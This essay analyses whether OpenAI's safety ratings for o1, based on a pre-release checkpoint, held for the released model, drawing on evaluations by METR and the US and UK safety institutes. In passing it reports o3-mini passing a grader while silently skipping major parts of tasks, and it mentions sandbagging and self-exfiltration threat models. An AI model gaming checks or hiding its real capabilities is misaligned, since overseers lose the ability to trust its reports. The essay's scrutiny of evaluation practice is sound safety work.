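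The snapshot also came with new features. Function calling let developers connect o1 to outside data and software, and Structured Outputs made its answers fit a format the developer chose. On December 6, Transformer had reported that OpenAI would also let developers customise o1 by training it further. Better tools or extra training can let a model do more even if its underlying capabilities have not changed. OpenAI accepted this in its 2025 framework, which listed significant new features and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) among the changes that could require a fresh assessment.

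### roon's explanations

roon was answering a different question, which was why o1's scores looked so poor. Besides blaming the tested checkpoint's weaker instruction following, roon wrote that the o1 on sale was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way". In the posts that Mowshowitz reproduced, roon had found o1 remarkably better than o1-preview at programming, and advised people to try it and mostly ignore the evaluations.

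This is in some tension with the official argument. OpenAI treated better instruction following as a small change that left the dangerous capability results intact, while roon gave poor instruction following as a reason those results were low. If roon was right, the same tests on the released model would probably have produced higher scores, and the results would still apply only in the sense that the risk ratings stayed the same. OpenAI came closer to this narrower claim in the o3-mini card, where it wrote that its "risk recommendations" remained valid for the final version. That could be true even if some of the scores had changed.

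roon's answer to the user who asked why OpenAI did not revise the paper, as quoted in *Reminder AI safety is also a behavioral economics problem*, a LessWrong post from later that month, had two parts. One was that progress was so fast that OpenAI had to write more of these cards. That explains why staff might have been short of time, and OpenAI made much the same point officially in 2025, when it argued that more frequent releases call for tests it can run at scale. But it is no reason to think that old results still hold. If anything, a checkpoint goes out of date sooner when progress is fast.

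Roon also argued that the preparedness tests are "more to certify that models aren't dangerous" than to show off what they can do. The LessWrong post loosely paraphrased this as an admission that the tests were annoying to run and that a rough approximation would do. That is a little unfair to roon, because a rough approximation is enough for some purposes.

### When a rough result is enough

Suppose the High level begins at a score of 60 on some test and the near-final checkpoint scored 20. Better instruction following might raise the released model's score to 30 or even 40. The published score would then understate the released model's ability, but the model would still be well below High. If the checkpoint had scored 55, a ten-point improvement would have been enough for the released model to reach High.

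Let S be the tested score, T the threshold, and G the most that later changes could add to the score. The safety conclusion carries over if S + G < T, so OpenAI needs only an upper limit on the improvement, not its exact size.

The best argument in OpenAI's favour is that someone deciding whether it may release o1 only needs to know which side of the threshold the model falls on. This argument holds even if the released model was clearly more capable than the tested one. A customer comparing o1 with o1-preview does need accurate scores, and Dylan Patel had good reason to be confused by the ones he saw.

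The ratings also support OpenAI's case. o1 was rated only Low in cybersecurity and model autonomy, where better tool use would matter most, so it would have had to rise two levels, to High, before OpenAI's rules blocked its release. It was already Medium in CBRN and persuasion, one level below High, but the tests in those categories depend more on knowledge and writing, which a change in formatting is less likely to improve.

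### The missing margin and bound

To prove that the results still applied, OpenAI would have to show how far below the threshold the tested version was and how much the later training could have added to its capabilities. It gave neither figure in the scope section of the revised card or in the December 17 announcement.

Outsiders could not easily work out the margin. In the 2023 framework, OpenAI defined High in words, and its sample scorecard has placeholders such as "X%" instead of scores. Internally, OpenAI had more specific thresholds for its indicators. According to the o3-mini card, the Safety Advisory Group looks more closely when a score reaches or approaches one of them. OpenAI may therefore have known roughly how large o1's margin was.

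Comparisons with human experts are a poor substitute for those thresholds. On the open-ended laboratory questions, o3-mini scored 23%, similar to o1, while the median expert scored 42%. That gap doesn't show how close the models were to High, because o3-mini matched the experts on BioLP-Bench, another test of laboratory knowledge, and OpenAI still rated it Medium.

The limit on later gains is harder to establish, because OpenAI treats its test scores as a lower bound. G has to cover any capability the testers failed to elicit from the near-final checkpoint, plus any that later training added. Mowshowitz quoted METR's estimate that around 70% of the failures it observed in the o1 version it tested were probably spurious.

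Suppose a hypothetical checkpoint solves 30 out of 100 tasks, and 49 of its 70 failures are spurious. If further training removes every spurious failure and the model then succeeds on all 49 tasks, its score rises to 79. If the training removes only half of the spurious failures and the model succeeds on half of those tasks, its score rises to about 42. Training in format and instruction following should remove such failures, so OpenAI could not safely assume that G was close to zero on tasks of this kind.

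In September, OpenAI had published a measurement of how much a model improved late in development on at least one test. The final o1-preview scored 81% on the multiple-choice ProtocolQA, up from 74.5% for the near-final version, although OpenAI described the final model's improvements as slight. A 6.5-point gain on one test does not limit how much o1 could have improved. Still, a few such comparisons from the preparedness tests would have given readers some idea of how much a model can change between its last tests and its release.

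OpenAI could also have used a more thorough method, the misuse-specific fine-tuning it had promised in 2023. If a model deliberately trained to help with hacking still falls well short of High, some general training in following instructions is very unlikely to raise it to that level. Such results for the near-final checkpoint would have given OpenAI a strong argument for carrying its ratings over.

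It is doubtful that OpenAI had results from fine-tuned versions of the model. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a former OpenAI employee praised the company for committing to test such versions but found only limited public evidence that it had done so. A commenter whose team had helped start this kind of testing in 2022 recalled thinking that the work would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of it. The Decoder's *OpenAI accelerates AI development security tests come under pressure* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had tested fine-tuned versions only of older, less capable models. The newspaper also quoted a former technical employee who called testing checkpoints bad practice, a criticism OpenAI rejected.

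In April 2025, OpenAI turned its inference about o1 into a general rule. If it fine-tunes a model already judged to be below High, the new version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have increased significantly. There was at least some reason to wonder whether o1's had, since an OpenAI employee was telling people that the released model was better than the one tested.

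## Whether the released o1 was more capable than the version tested

OpenAI does not seem to have published side-by-side scores for the near-final checkpoint and the December 5 release, so any comparison is indirect. The most useful evidence is scores for a slightly later version of o1 and reports from outside testers who saw how an earlier version failed. The released model was probably somewhat better at tasks that need tools, but there is little sign that it had more knowledge.

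### Coding scores

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. The model gets a program's code and a description of the problem, and has to change the code so that it passes tests the model cannot see. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 93 developers with Python experience screened the tasks because some in the original set were unclear. Of the 500 tasks OpenAI kept, the developers estimated that 196 would take less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

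On December 17, OpenAI reported SWE-bench Verified scores of 48.9% for the new snapshot and 41.3% for o1-preview. Neither is the near-final checkpoint, but that checkpoint probably scored around 41% as well. OpenAI counts SWE-bench Verified among its tests of model autonomy, and Mowshowitz complained that the card's charts on autonomy showed no improvement over o1-preview. The estimate is rough because he was describing the charts as a group.

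The 7.6-point gap is probably too large to be due to chance. If OpenAI used the same 477 tasks as in the o3-mini card, the snapshot solved about 36 more of them than o1-preview did. The standard error of a score p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 2.3 points for each model and 3.2 points for the difference between them. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 2% of the time. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because both models would have attempted the same tasks, and an unusually easy set would have helped both.

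Differences in how OpenAI ran the test are a bigger concern. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of AI agents, lists GPT-4o at 23.2% with the public scaffold SWE-agent and 38.8% with another, Agentless. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranges from 52.8% to 63.7%. Scores can differ even with the same scaffold. When OpenAI introduced the test, it reported 33.2% for GPT-4o with Agentless, 5.6 points below the survey's figure, perhaps because the model or the scaffold later changed. The research group Epoch AI runs its own version of the test, and its *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved significantly after a February 2026 upgrade to the scaffold, the test environments and the limits on how much text a model may use. If OpenAI used different set-ups for o1-preview and the snapshot, that alone could account for the 7.6-point difference.

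In the o3-mini card, OpenAI put o1 at 48% and said that it had used Agentless for every model except the version of o3-mini with internal tools. That score is close to the snapshot's 48.9%, so the December figures probably came from much the same method.

OpenAI's scoring rule also affects what a higher score means. With Agentless, each model had five tries at a task, and OpenAI averaged only the tries that produced some change to the code. A model that produces nothing usable on three tries, a wrong fix on one and a correct fix on one scores 50% for that task, rather than the 20% it would get if all five tries counted. Some formatting errors therefore don't lower the score, but a model that produces nothing on all five tries still fails the task. A gain on this test could come partly from better formatting, though it likely includes some improvement in coding.

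OpenAI has since stopped using the test. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) calls it increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the problems or their solutions during training. Contamination matters less when comparing two versions of o1 with the same base model, because both would have had the same pre-training data.

The snapshot had also been through another round of post-training after December 5. This problem is harder to resolve, because some of the improvement may have come too late to be in the model that customers received at launch. Probably not all of it came that late, since roon was already saying on launch day that the released o1 was better than the tested one. But the published scores do not show how much of the improvement came before the release.

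### Uneven gains

OpenAI published results on several other tests with the December 17 snapshot, and the gains over o1-preview varied enormously.

| Test | What it measures | o1-preview | December 17 snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Hard high school mathematics | 42.0% | 79.2% |
| LiveBench (coding) | Programming problems | 52.3% | 76.6% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 85.5% | 96.4% |
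| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 41.3% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 73.3% | 75.7% |
| MMLU | Broad knowledge | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| MGSM | School mathematics in several languages | 90.8% | 89.3% |

On SimpleQA, which mostly tests whether a model can recall facts, o1 did hardly better than o1-preview, as one would expect if OpenAI's defence is right. If months of work between the two models added so little factual knowledge, the last few weeks of post-training are unlikely to have added much.

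The table probably overstates how much o1 improved after the preparedness tests, because most of the large gains in mathematics came earlier. In September, OpenAI had already reported 74.4% on the AIME for a version of o1 still in development, and the near-final checkpoint was probably about as good.

Scores also do not always rise as a model develops. Between the September version and the December 17 snapshot, o1's score rose by 4.8 points on the AIME but fell by 1.6 on GPQA Diamond. Changes of this size may be noise or reflect different settings, since o1-preview's AIME score was 44.6% in September and 42.0% in December. A developer can also deliberately give up a little performance to make a model cheaper or faster. OpenAI reported that the December 17 version of o1 used 60% fewer reasoning tokens (short pieces of text) on average than o1-preview. Dylan Patel had suspected that shorter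 thinking made o1 worse. OpenAI does seem to have shortened o1's thinking, but the model still did better on most of these tests.

The near-final checkpoint was therefore probably much better than o1-preview at mathematics, but no better at autonomous work. This is odd if both depend on general reasoning ability. Trouble with tools and formats would explain the difference, because an exam question needs only a final answer, while an autonomous task may need dozens of valid commands. Or o1's training may have helped more with short, self-contained problems than with long practical ones.

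The o3-mini card gives some support to the second explanation. At the end of January, OpenAI still reported that o1-preview scored highest overall on its agentic tasks, such as setting up an AI model on a server. With ten attempts at each of the 75 machine learning competitions in MLE-bench, o1-preview also did best, earning at least a bronze medal in 37% of them. With fewer attempts, o1 and o1-preview were about level.

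How much this counts against roon depends on which version of o1 OpenAI used. The company wrote that comparison figures for models already on sale, such as GPT-4o and o1-mini, came from their latest versions. If the same was true of o1, even the later versions still did not outperform o1-preview on these tasks, and roon's claim that o1 was better "in every meaningful way" was too strong. If OpenAI instead reused its results from the near-final checkpoint, they are not evidence of how the released model performed.

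### What the government institutes found

The American and British institutes compared their pre-release version of o1 with o1-preview, GPT-4o and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each ran its own tests in hacking, biology and software development, but the British institute did not publish its biology results.

NIST judged o1 largely on par with the other models, except in cryptography, where it was more capable. The main scores outside biology were as follows.

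| Test | Tested o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| US AISI: 40 hacking challenges, ten attempts each | 45% | 35% |
| UK AISI: hacking, technical non-expert level, ten attempts each | 79% | 90% |
| UK AISI: hacking, apprentice level, ten attempts each | 36% | 46% |
| US AISI: improving machine learning models | 48% | 49% |
| UK AISI: software engineering | 50% | 67% |
| UK AISI: general reasoning | 57% | 58% |

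NIST reports a score of 36% for o1 on apprentice-level tasks, which suit someone with one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity. The results section of the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI gives the same figure, but a summary earlier in that report gives 46%. The higher figure is probably a slip, because it appears only in that summary and is identical to the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score.

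Small samples make several of these gaps unreliable. On the American hacking challenges, o1's lead of ten points comes to four challenges, and the standard error on each model's score was about eight points. The results on individual challenges are more informative than the totals. o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three more, all in cryptography. It solved one of those three on all ten attempts, and no other model solved it once. The first human team to solve it in the original competition took 42 minutes.

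o1 did much worse on some tasks that depended on using tools correctly. The clearest case is a British test called Bugged Tools, in which the model has to answer questions with the help of tools that may be faulty, and give a correct answer itself when it notices a fault. On a single attempt, o1 succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 73% for o1-preview and 72% for the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. UK AISI ran 1,000 variants of this task ten times each, so luck cannot explain a gap of nearly 50 points. It would be strange for a successor model to have lost that much reasoning ability, particularly one that had just solved new problems in cryptography. Trouble with tool calls is the more natural explanation.

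Random formatting slips may not be the whole explanation, though. If o1 had a 24% chance of success on every attempt at every variant, it would have solved about 94% of the variants at least once in ten attempts, but it solved 64%. So it must have failed repeatedly on some variants, which random slips would not produce. It may have consistently misunderstood how certain tools worked, or been bad at noticing certain faults.

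Across all 14 of UK AISI's shorter task families, o1 averaged 55% on a single attempt and o1-preview averaged 60%. When the institute counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded (or any of three, for some tasks), o1 scored 84% and o1-preview 80%. Neither gap is large enough to mean much on its own, but the reversal is what one would expect if o1 could often do the work but often made a mistake along the way. Training that made such a model more consistent could raise its single-attempt score considerably without teaching it to solve anything new.

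Some results do not fit this account. o1 beat o1-preview at all three difficulty levels of GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve web browsing, so it could use some tools well. It also did better than o1-preview on a test of finding information in local copies of papers and websites. The formatting problems must have affected some tasks much more than others, and better formatting would not have raised every score.

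The scaffold may also have suited the other models better. For its software and reasoning tests, UK AISI ran practice tasks with GPT-4o and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fixed the serious errors it found, and otherwise did not tune the scaffold to improve performance. The institutes made some changes for o1 as well, but problems specific to o1 could easily have remained. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 17-point lead in software engineering may therefore be partly due to the testers having seen its mistakes before o1's.

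US AISI tested the models on biology with LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. It gave them a programming tool for the questions on DNA and protein sequences and on cloning. On the sequence questions, the tool improved o1's score significantly and brought it close to that of human experts. Staff first had to do several trial runs, read the logs and fix common errors, such as the model's failure to mark special characters properly in its code. Without that work, US AISI would probably have underestimated what o1 could do with the tool. On questions about laboratory protocols, where the models had no tools, o1 scored below the experts. Better formatting would probably not have changed that result much.

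The institutes' own data therefore supported their caution that a version better suited to tools might score higher. UK AISI also said that it did not have enough time to assess the upper limit of o1's hacking abilities. Neither institute tested the December 5 release, so their findings show where the tested version had room to improve but not how much of that improvement OpenAI achieved.

### METR's test

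METR looked more closely at why the version of o1 it tested failed. According to its *Evaluation reports*, METR takes no payment from developers for this kind of work.

Its finding that o1 matched people who had two hours for each task does not mean that o1 could reliably do two hours of skilled work, because people with that limit fail many of the harder tasks. The result was still strong for the time. Mowshowitz noted that two hours was twice the human time that Claude Sonnet had matched.

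METR did not consider this result a good upper bound on o1's capabilities, for reasons Mowshowitz quoted from the card. Performance had risen significantly once METR's staff began adapting the scaffold, which suggested that more work would improve it further. METR judged around 70% of the failures to be probably spurious, and these included incorrect tool use. OpenAI had not told METR which tool formats it had used in training. The model had also solved a reasoning problem that METR had never seen a public model solve. A model that can solve such a problem but keeps misusing its tools is probably more capable than its score indicates.

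Mowshowitz concluded that the tool failures would be "super easy to fix". A METR staff member replied that it was indeed hard to put an upper limit on o1's abilities, but thought his conclusion went too far. METR defines "spurious" failures broadly, including many that small changes to a scaffold would not fix. In its experiments with earlier models, about half of the failures it classed as spurious could be fixed with little effort.

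A made-up example shows what these proportions could mean. Suppose an agent succeeds on 40 of 100 attempts.

1. It fails on the other 60. If 70% of those failures are spurious, that makes 42.
2. If half of the spurious failures are easy to fix, that makes 21.
3. If the agent then succeeds on all 21, its score rises from 40% to 61%.

The 61% is a maximum for easy fixes alone, because a model with working tools may still fail for lack of ability. In the example, 58 attempts had no spurious failure, and the agent succeeded on 40 of them, or 69%. If it did equally well on the 21 repaired attempts, it would gain 14 or 15 successes and finish at about 54%. Even this may be too high, because the tasks on which the tools broke down could be harder than average.

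On the same assumptions, an agent that starts at 20% could reach 48%, while one that starts at 80% could reach only 87%. Low scores on agent tasks are therefore the most likely to change a lot when a developer fixes formatting.

These figures are only a loose guide to the difference between the two versions of o1. The staff member estimated what people could fix by changing the scaffold, whereas OpenAI changed the model itself. OpenAI's training might have removed more or fewer of the failures than a scaffold could. METR's checkpoint may also have been older than the one OpenAI used for its preparedness tests, in which case OpenAI might have fixed some of the problems before running those tests.

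The METR staff member expected, from experience with o1-preview, that o1 and o1 pro would show similar gains in the months after release. A few days of human effort had substantially improved o1-preview's performance on agent tasks, and outside developers had found further gains in coding after its release by using better scaffolds. If o1 followed the same pattern, even an accurate score for the December 5 release would soon have understated what people could do with it.

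### Why small formatting errors matter so much

Formatting errors lower scores much more on tasks with many steps. Suppose a task requires 50 tool calls, and 2% of the model's calls contain a formatting error that ends the attempt. The chance of getting through all 50 is 0.98^50, or about 36%. If further training cuts the error rate to 0.5%, the chance rises to about 78%. A model that could solve 60% of such tasks with perfect formatting would see its score rise from about 22% to about 47%, with no change in its understanding of the tasks.

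On a test with one answer per question, the same training would raise the share of properly formatted answers from 98% to 99.5%, and the score by only about one point. OpenAI's results on biological knowledge were therefore safer to apply to the released o1 than those on hacking or autonomous coding.

Models can recover from a failed command more easily in real scaffolds than in this example, because they usually get an error message and can try again. But each retry uses up part of the model's message allowance. In US AISI's hacking tests, each attempt ended after 100 messages, with one tool call per message, so a model that wasted a third of its calls would have had only 67 left for the challenge. o1 kept solving new challenges late in the allowance, after the other models had mostly levelled off, so wasted messages may have hurt its results more than theirs. Long records of failed commands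 can also confuse a model. When o3-mini kept calling a tool that did not exist, OpenAI thought the resulting long conversations had probably hurt its performance further.

US AISI and UK AISI warned that an automatic grader could fail work over a minor formatting error, even if a person would accept it. UK AISI did not read every attempt on its software and reasoning tests, so it could not say how often this happened.

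Instruction following has a less predictable effect on scores than formatting. A model that ignores part of a task will usually fail, but sometimes it gets credit it has not earned. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI reported that the model occasionally passed the automatic grader on some of the hardest agentic tasks, but staff who read the records found that it had silently left out major parts of the work. In several attempts it had set up an easier AI model than the one the task specified. OpenAI did not count these as passes. If the check had been less careful, a model that followed instructions better might have scored lower, because it would have attempted the harder job and sometimes failed.

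In all these cases, the base model can stay unchanged. So OpenAI was probably right that the two versions of o1 had much the same underlying knowledge, and roon was probably right that the released version performed better. The two claims conflict only if a test score is supposed to measure only that knowledge.

The size of the difference would also have depended on who was testing. OpenAI's staff knew which tool formats the model had seen in training and could build their scaffolds to match, so the near-final checkpoint may have made fewer formatting errors for them than for METR. But o3-mini scored 0% on OpenAI's own code changes, which shows that inside knowledge did not always prevent such failures. Better format following would have helped most with unfamiliar software, which is most of what customers connect to a model. The released o1 may therefore have improved on the near-final checkpoint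 more for customers than in OpenAI's own tests.

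## Whether the difference could have changed o1's risk rating

OpenAI rated o1 Medium for persuasion and CBRN, and Low for cybersecurity and model autonomy. The released model was probably better with tools than the checkpoint OpenAI based those ratings on, but a better model does not necessarily belong in a higher category.

OpenAI's rules allowed it to release any model rated Medium or below after mitigation. If o1 deserved Medium in a category where OpenAI gave it Low, readers got a false picture of the model, but OpenAI could still release it. If o1 deserved High where OpenAI gave it Medium, the rules barred the release until better safeguards brought the risk down. Mowshowitz would not have been surprised if o1 was really Medium in more areas, but he would have been surprised by a High. He strongly suspected that OpenAI's autonomy and cybersecurity tests had the same spurious failures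 that METR found.

A mistaken Low rating could still have had practical consequences, because OpenAI attached precautions to its Medium ratings. For o1, these included new refusal policies on CBRN, refusals of political persuasion tasks and closer monitoring of users. When o3-mini reached Medium for autonomy, OpenAI listed a new precaution, developing threat models for self-improvement and for a model copying itself out of the company's control. If o1 already belonged at Medium, OpenAI may have started that work about eight weeks late. Any delay probably did little harm, since the work was meant to prepare for more capable models.

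### The comparison with o3-mini

On January 31, 2025, o3-mini became the first model that OpenAI rated Medium for autonomy. OpenAI attributed the rating to the model's improved coding and research engineering, and singled out its SWE-bench Verified result as the reason for the increase. It ruled out High because o3-mini did poorly on tests of real machine learning research. The o3-mini system card also has results for o1.

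| Test | o3-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, public scaffold (Agentless) | 39% | 48% |
| SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's internal tools | 61% | Not tested |
| 18 coding problems from OpenAI's job interviews | 92% | Lower |
| 97 multiple-choice interview questions | Level with o1 | Level with o3-mini |
| MLE-bench (machine learning competitions) | With ten attempts, over 10 points below o1-preview | With few attempts, about level with o1-preview |
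| Reproducing code changes by OpenAI staff | 0%, the lowest of the models tested | Higher |

With the same scaffold, o1 scored nine points higher than o3-mini on the test that decided o3-mini's rating. OpenAI's internal tools raised o3-mini's score by about 22 points, to 61%. o1 would have needed a gain of only 13 points to match that score.

The definitions in the 2023 framework also suggest that o1 was near the line. OpenAI defined Low autonomy as taking single actions on explicit instruction, which poorly describes a model that fixes nearly half of a set of real software problems. A model could reach Medium by completing well-specified coding tasks, with basic scaffolding, on "a standalone, toy, or handcrafted repository", meaning a small or artificial collection of code. The SWE-bench tasks come from real projects and are generally harder. On a literal reading, even o1-preview, at 41%,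 might have qualified. But OpenAI did not say how often a model had to succeed, and it could reasonably have wanted more than half.

None of this proves that OpenAI misrated o1. The Safety Advisory Group weighed several tests together, and o3-mini was clearly better on the interview coding problems. o1 might also have gained less from the internal tools, which OpenAI built for repeated editing and debugging, because its pre-release version had trouble with tool calls. OpenAI (2025) rated GPT-4.5, a large model released in February 2025, Low for autonomy and reported that it did worse than o1 on most preparedness tests. So o1 fell somewhere between a model rated Low and a model rated Medium, and a careful reviewer could have given it either rating.

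If o1 was misrated, the scaffold was probably a bigger cause than the checkpoint. The extra training added perhaps seven points on SWE-bench Verified, about a third of what o3-mini gained from better tools. The two effects may have reinforced each other, though, since better format following helps most with a scaffold that requires many tool calls. OpenAI could have tested this by running the released o1 with its internal tools.

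### How far o1 was from High

OpenAI did not publish the scores it used to set the threshold for High, but later models give a rough idea of where it was. The most useful case is deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, which ran on an early version of o3. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) rated it Medium for cybersecurity, the first model to receive that rating.

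OpenAI based the rating on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text. It gave each model 12 attempts at each challenge and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Model | High school level | Collegiate level | Professional level | Cybersecurity rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 53% | 16% | 2% | Low |
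| o3-mini | 61% | 21% | 21% | Low |
| Deep research, without browsing | 82% | 55% | 47% | Medium |
| Deep research, with browsing | 92% | 91% | 70% | Medium |

OpenAI wrote that deep research, even without browsing, scored nearly three times as high as o1 on the collegiate challenges. That puts o1 at around 20%, close to the scores of two models that OpenAI rated Low. The o1 score came from a slightly older set of challenges and may be an underestimate, but OpenAI had since changed fewer than a tenth of them.

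The bottom row shows how far o1 was from High. Deep research could browse, and it sometimes found published solutions instead of working them out, which inflated its scores. OpenAI judged that it fell short of High even with those attempts included. A few weeks of training in instruction following would not have taken o1 from around 20% on the collegiate challenges to above 90%. Deep research also solved 70% of the professional challenges without reaching High, which matters because the threshold may have depended mainly on those.

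Repeated attempts also make these scores less sensitive to formatting errors than the SWE-bench scores are. Suppose a model can solve a challenge, but a random tool error ruins 80% of its attempts. The chance that all 12 attempts fail is 0.8^12, or about 7%, so the model would still usually get credit. This assumes that o1, like later models, had 12 attempts, which is likely because OpenAI compared their scores directly. Repetition does not help if the model misunderstands a tool in the same way every time, and the British institute's results suggest that its version of o1 sometimes did. A mistaken Low rating for cybersecurity is therefore possible, but less likely than one for autonomy.

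The margin was smaller for biological weapons. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that several tests showed its models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, a capability that would have meant a High rating. On some of those tests, o1 scored close to deep research. On questions about hazardous biology, o1 scored 86% and deep research scored 90%. On problems in virology experiments, o1 scored 59%, while deep research scored 55% with safety training and 62% without it.

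OpenAI rated deep research Medium even though it could look things up and o1 could not. Biosecurity experts who tried the version without safety training found it meaningfully better than o1 at reasoning about new threats, but an analysis of 31 attempts to design one found that none reached High. Since this model was not High, it seems unlikely that the released o1 could have been.

A High rating for persuasion was unlikely too. OpenAI reported that arguments by o1, o3-mini and GPT-4o were all more persuasive than about 80–90% of human responses on a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. When people compared short political messages, they preferred o1's to GPT-4o's 53.3% of the time. Better instruction following would not turn so small an advantage into the ability to change national opinion. OpenAI later decided to handle persuasion outside the framework, according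 to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

These comparisons show that o1's ratings were roughly consistent with those of later models, but OpenAI assigned all of the ratings. If it set its thresholds too high, or underestimated every model in the same way, the ratings could be consistent and still wrong. Mowshowitz had written in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, his December 2023 review of the policy, that the High threshold for autonomy seemed too high.

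### Lower and upper bounds

Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had a lower bound on o1's abilities but needed an upper one. A test score shows only that the model is at least that capable. To show that o1 was below a given threshold, OpenAI needed an upper bound on its capability that was also below that threshold.

The difference affects o1's ratings unevenly. Successful attempts could show that o1 had reached Medium for CBRN, but not that it was below High. The Low ratings for cybersecurity and autonomy depended entirely on what o1 had failed to do, so they were the easiest to get wrong with a checkpoint that struggled with tools.

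The METR staff member who replied to Mowshowitz argued that testers can prove a model has an ability by finding one prompt that works, but cannot prove it lacks the ability, because nobody can try every prompt. In practice, someone who argues that a model cannot do something is assuming that the testers tried as hard as users will after release. That is almost never true, since the testers are a small team with a few weeks, while a very large number of users have months. A commenter on *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* made the related point that the most capable version of a model does not exist yet on release day, because people go on building better scaffolds for it.

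OpenAI needed an upper bound on its models' capabilities more than its talk of lower bounds suggests, because it relied on claims about what the models could not do. In April 2025, it wrote that until then "our models' own limitations have given us confidence" that they were safe to deploy. It said that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI accepted the need for an upper bound in at least one case, when a model deliberately does worse on tests than in real use. One response it proposed was to rely on "a conservative upper bound" of the model's honest results.

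The METR staff member proposed giving testers some advantage over later users, such as a model without refusal training or a small amount of fine-tuning. If biologists with an unrestricted model cannot get it to help with a weapon, a member of the public with the restricted version will probably fail too. This gives OpenAI a reason to believe that its score is above what most users could achieve, but it is not proof, because some users may be more skilled or patient than the testers.

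### What pre-mitigation testing added

OpenAI did give its testers one of these advantages, access to models without refusal training. The METR staff member credited the company with giving experts such models in its early biology tests, and the pre-mitigation versions in later system cards serve the same purpose. OpenAI gave seven biologists a week with the pre-mitigation o3-mini. Ten radiological and nuclear experts had 123 conversations with it and initially rated eight of them High. Additional expert reviewers lowered all eight to Medium or Low. When OpenAI gave the same prompts to the version with safety training, all the responses were rated Low, mostly because the model refused.

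Testing of this kind can reveal knowledge that an ordinary user would have trouble getting, though OpenAI acknowledged that people who use a model for weeks or months may find things its tests miss. But for CBRN, the testers probably gained more of an advantage over the public from removing refusals than they could have lost from the difference between two checkpoints of o1.

The advantage of pre-mitigation testing was much smaller for autonomy. A request to fix a software bug is unlikely to trigger a refusal, so removing refusals helps little, and the model can still make errors in its tool calls. Both versions of o3-mini scored 0% on reproducing code changes by OpenAI's staff. On the machine learning competitions, a version of o1-preview with safety training got the best result. Pre-mitigation testing therefore helped most with CBRN, where o1 was already rated Medium, and least with the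 kind of task on which the released model had probably improved.

Fine-tuning could have helped more with such tasks. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI compared 16 combinations of model and scaffold on three laboratory tasks. One involved AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Only a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o succeeded at it, on one attempt in ten. Every version of o1, o1-preview and o3-mini failed, though these models are newer and generally stronger. This is weak evidence that fine-tuning helped, because the fine-tuned model succeeded only once and failed the other two tasks completely.

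Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee who wrote the post on testing the most capable versions, said in a reply to a comment there that AI companies sometimes have specialised versions of a model internally and do not seem to test even those. Fortune (2025) reported that Adler later criticised OpenAI's 2025 framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, although he was happy overall that the company had updated it. The METR staff member thought that, for practical and economic reasons, developers rarely give testers a substantial advantage.

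OpenAI's testing therefore came closest to an upper bound on o1's abilities for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. For cybersecurity, the main reassurance is that a later model scored much higher than o1 and was still not rated High. For autonomy, OpenAI had the least protection against a mistaken rating, and o1 was also closest to the next level. That level was Medium, so the most likely mistake would not have stopped the release.

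### What the 2023 framework required

The 2023 framework left the choice of checkpoint to OpenAI's judgement. Its release rule applied if OpenAI's models reached High or were "forecasted to reach" it, so the company expected to draw conclusions about models it had not yet tested. The rule is therefore hard to read as requiring a full set of tests on the exact version that customers would receive.

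However, the forecasting clause does not fully support what OpenAI did with o1. It allowed the company to stop a release because of what a model might become, but it did not make good results from an earlier version enough to approve a later one. OpenAI still had to judge whether the last round of training had caused a "non-trivial capability change", the condition for further tests. It could reasonably answer no for knowledge of biology, but the answer is much less clear for autonomous work.

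Critics could also cite the sample scorecard, where OpenAI said it would use the "best known capability elicitation techniques" to determine both the pre-mitigation and post-mitigation ratings. If staff already had a version of o1 that followed instructions better, testing it was an obvious way to elicit more of the model's capabilities. OpenAI could reply that the better version was not ready in time for weeks of testing. But it could probably have rerun at least some of the autonomy tests on the release version fairly quickly, since it published a SWE-bench Verified score for the December 17 snapshot 12 days after the launch.

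In his 2023 review, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz warned that the policy relied on OpenAI honouring its spirit. The o1 release illustrates his concern, since OpenAI could follow the policy's text and still leave customers with ratings based on a different version of the model. Critics who want to hold OpenAI to the 2023 wording have a stronger case on its explicit promise of misuse-specific fine-tuning than on its choice of checkpoint.

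## How OpenAI described tested versions after o1

OpenAI changed its practice with its next reasoning model, o3-mini. In that model's card, released on January 31, 2025, OpenAI listed the tested checkpoints near the start and said it had run most of the tests on the model it was launching. It dropped the list from its next two major cards but kept running automated tests on the final versions.

### The o3-mini card

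In the card's "Scope of testing" section, OpenAI named two versions, o3-mini-near-final-checkpoint and o3-mini, "the launched checkpoint". As in the revised o1 card, it wrote that the two shared a base model and differed only by small, incremental post-training. But OpenAI relied much less on the earlier version than it had for o1. It used that version for red teaming and for two persuasion tests with human judges, and wrote that it ran all other evaluations on the final model.

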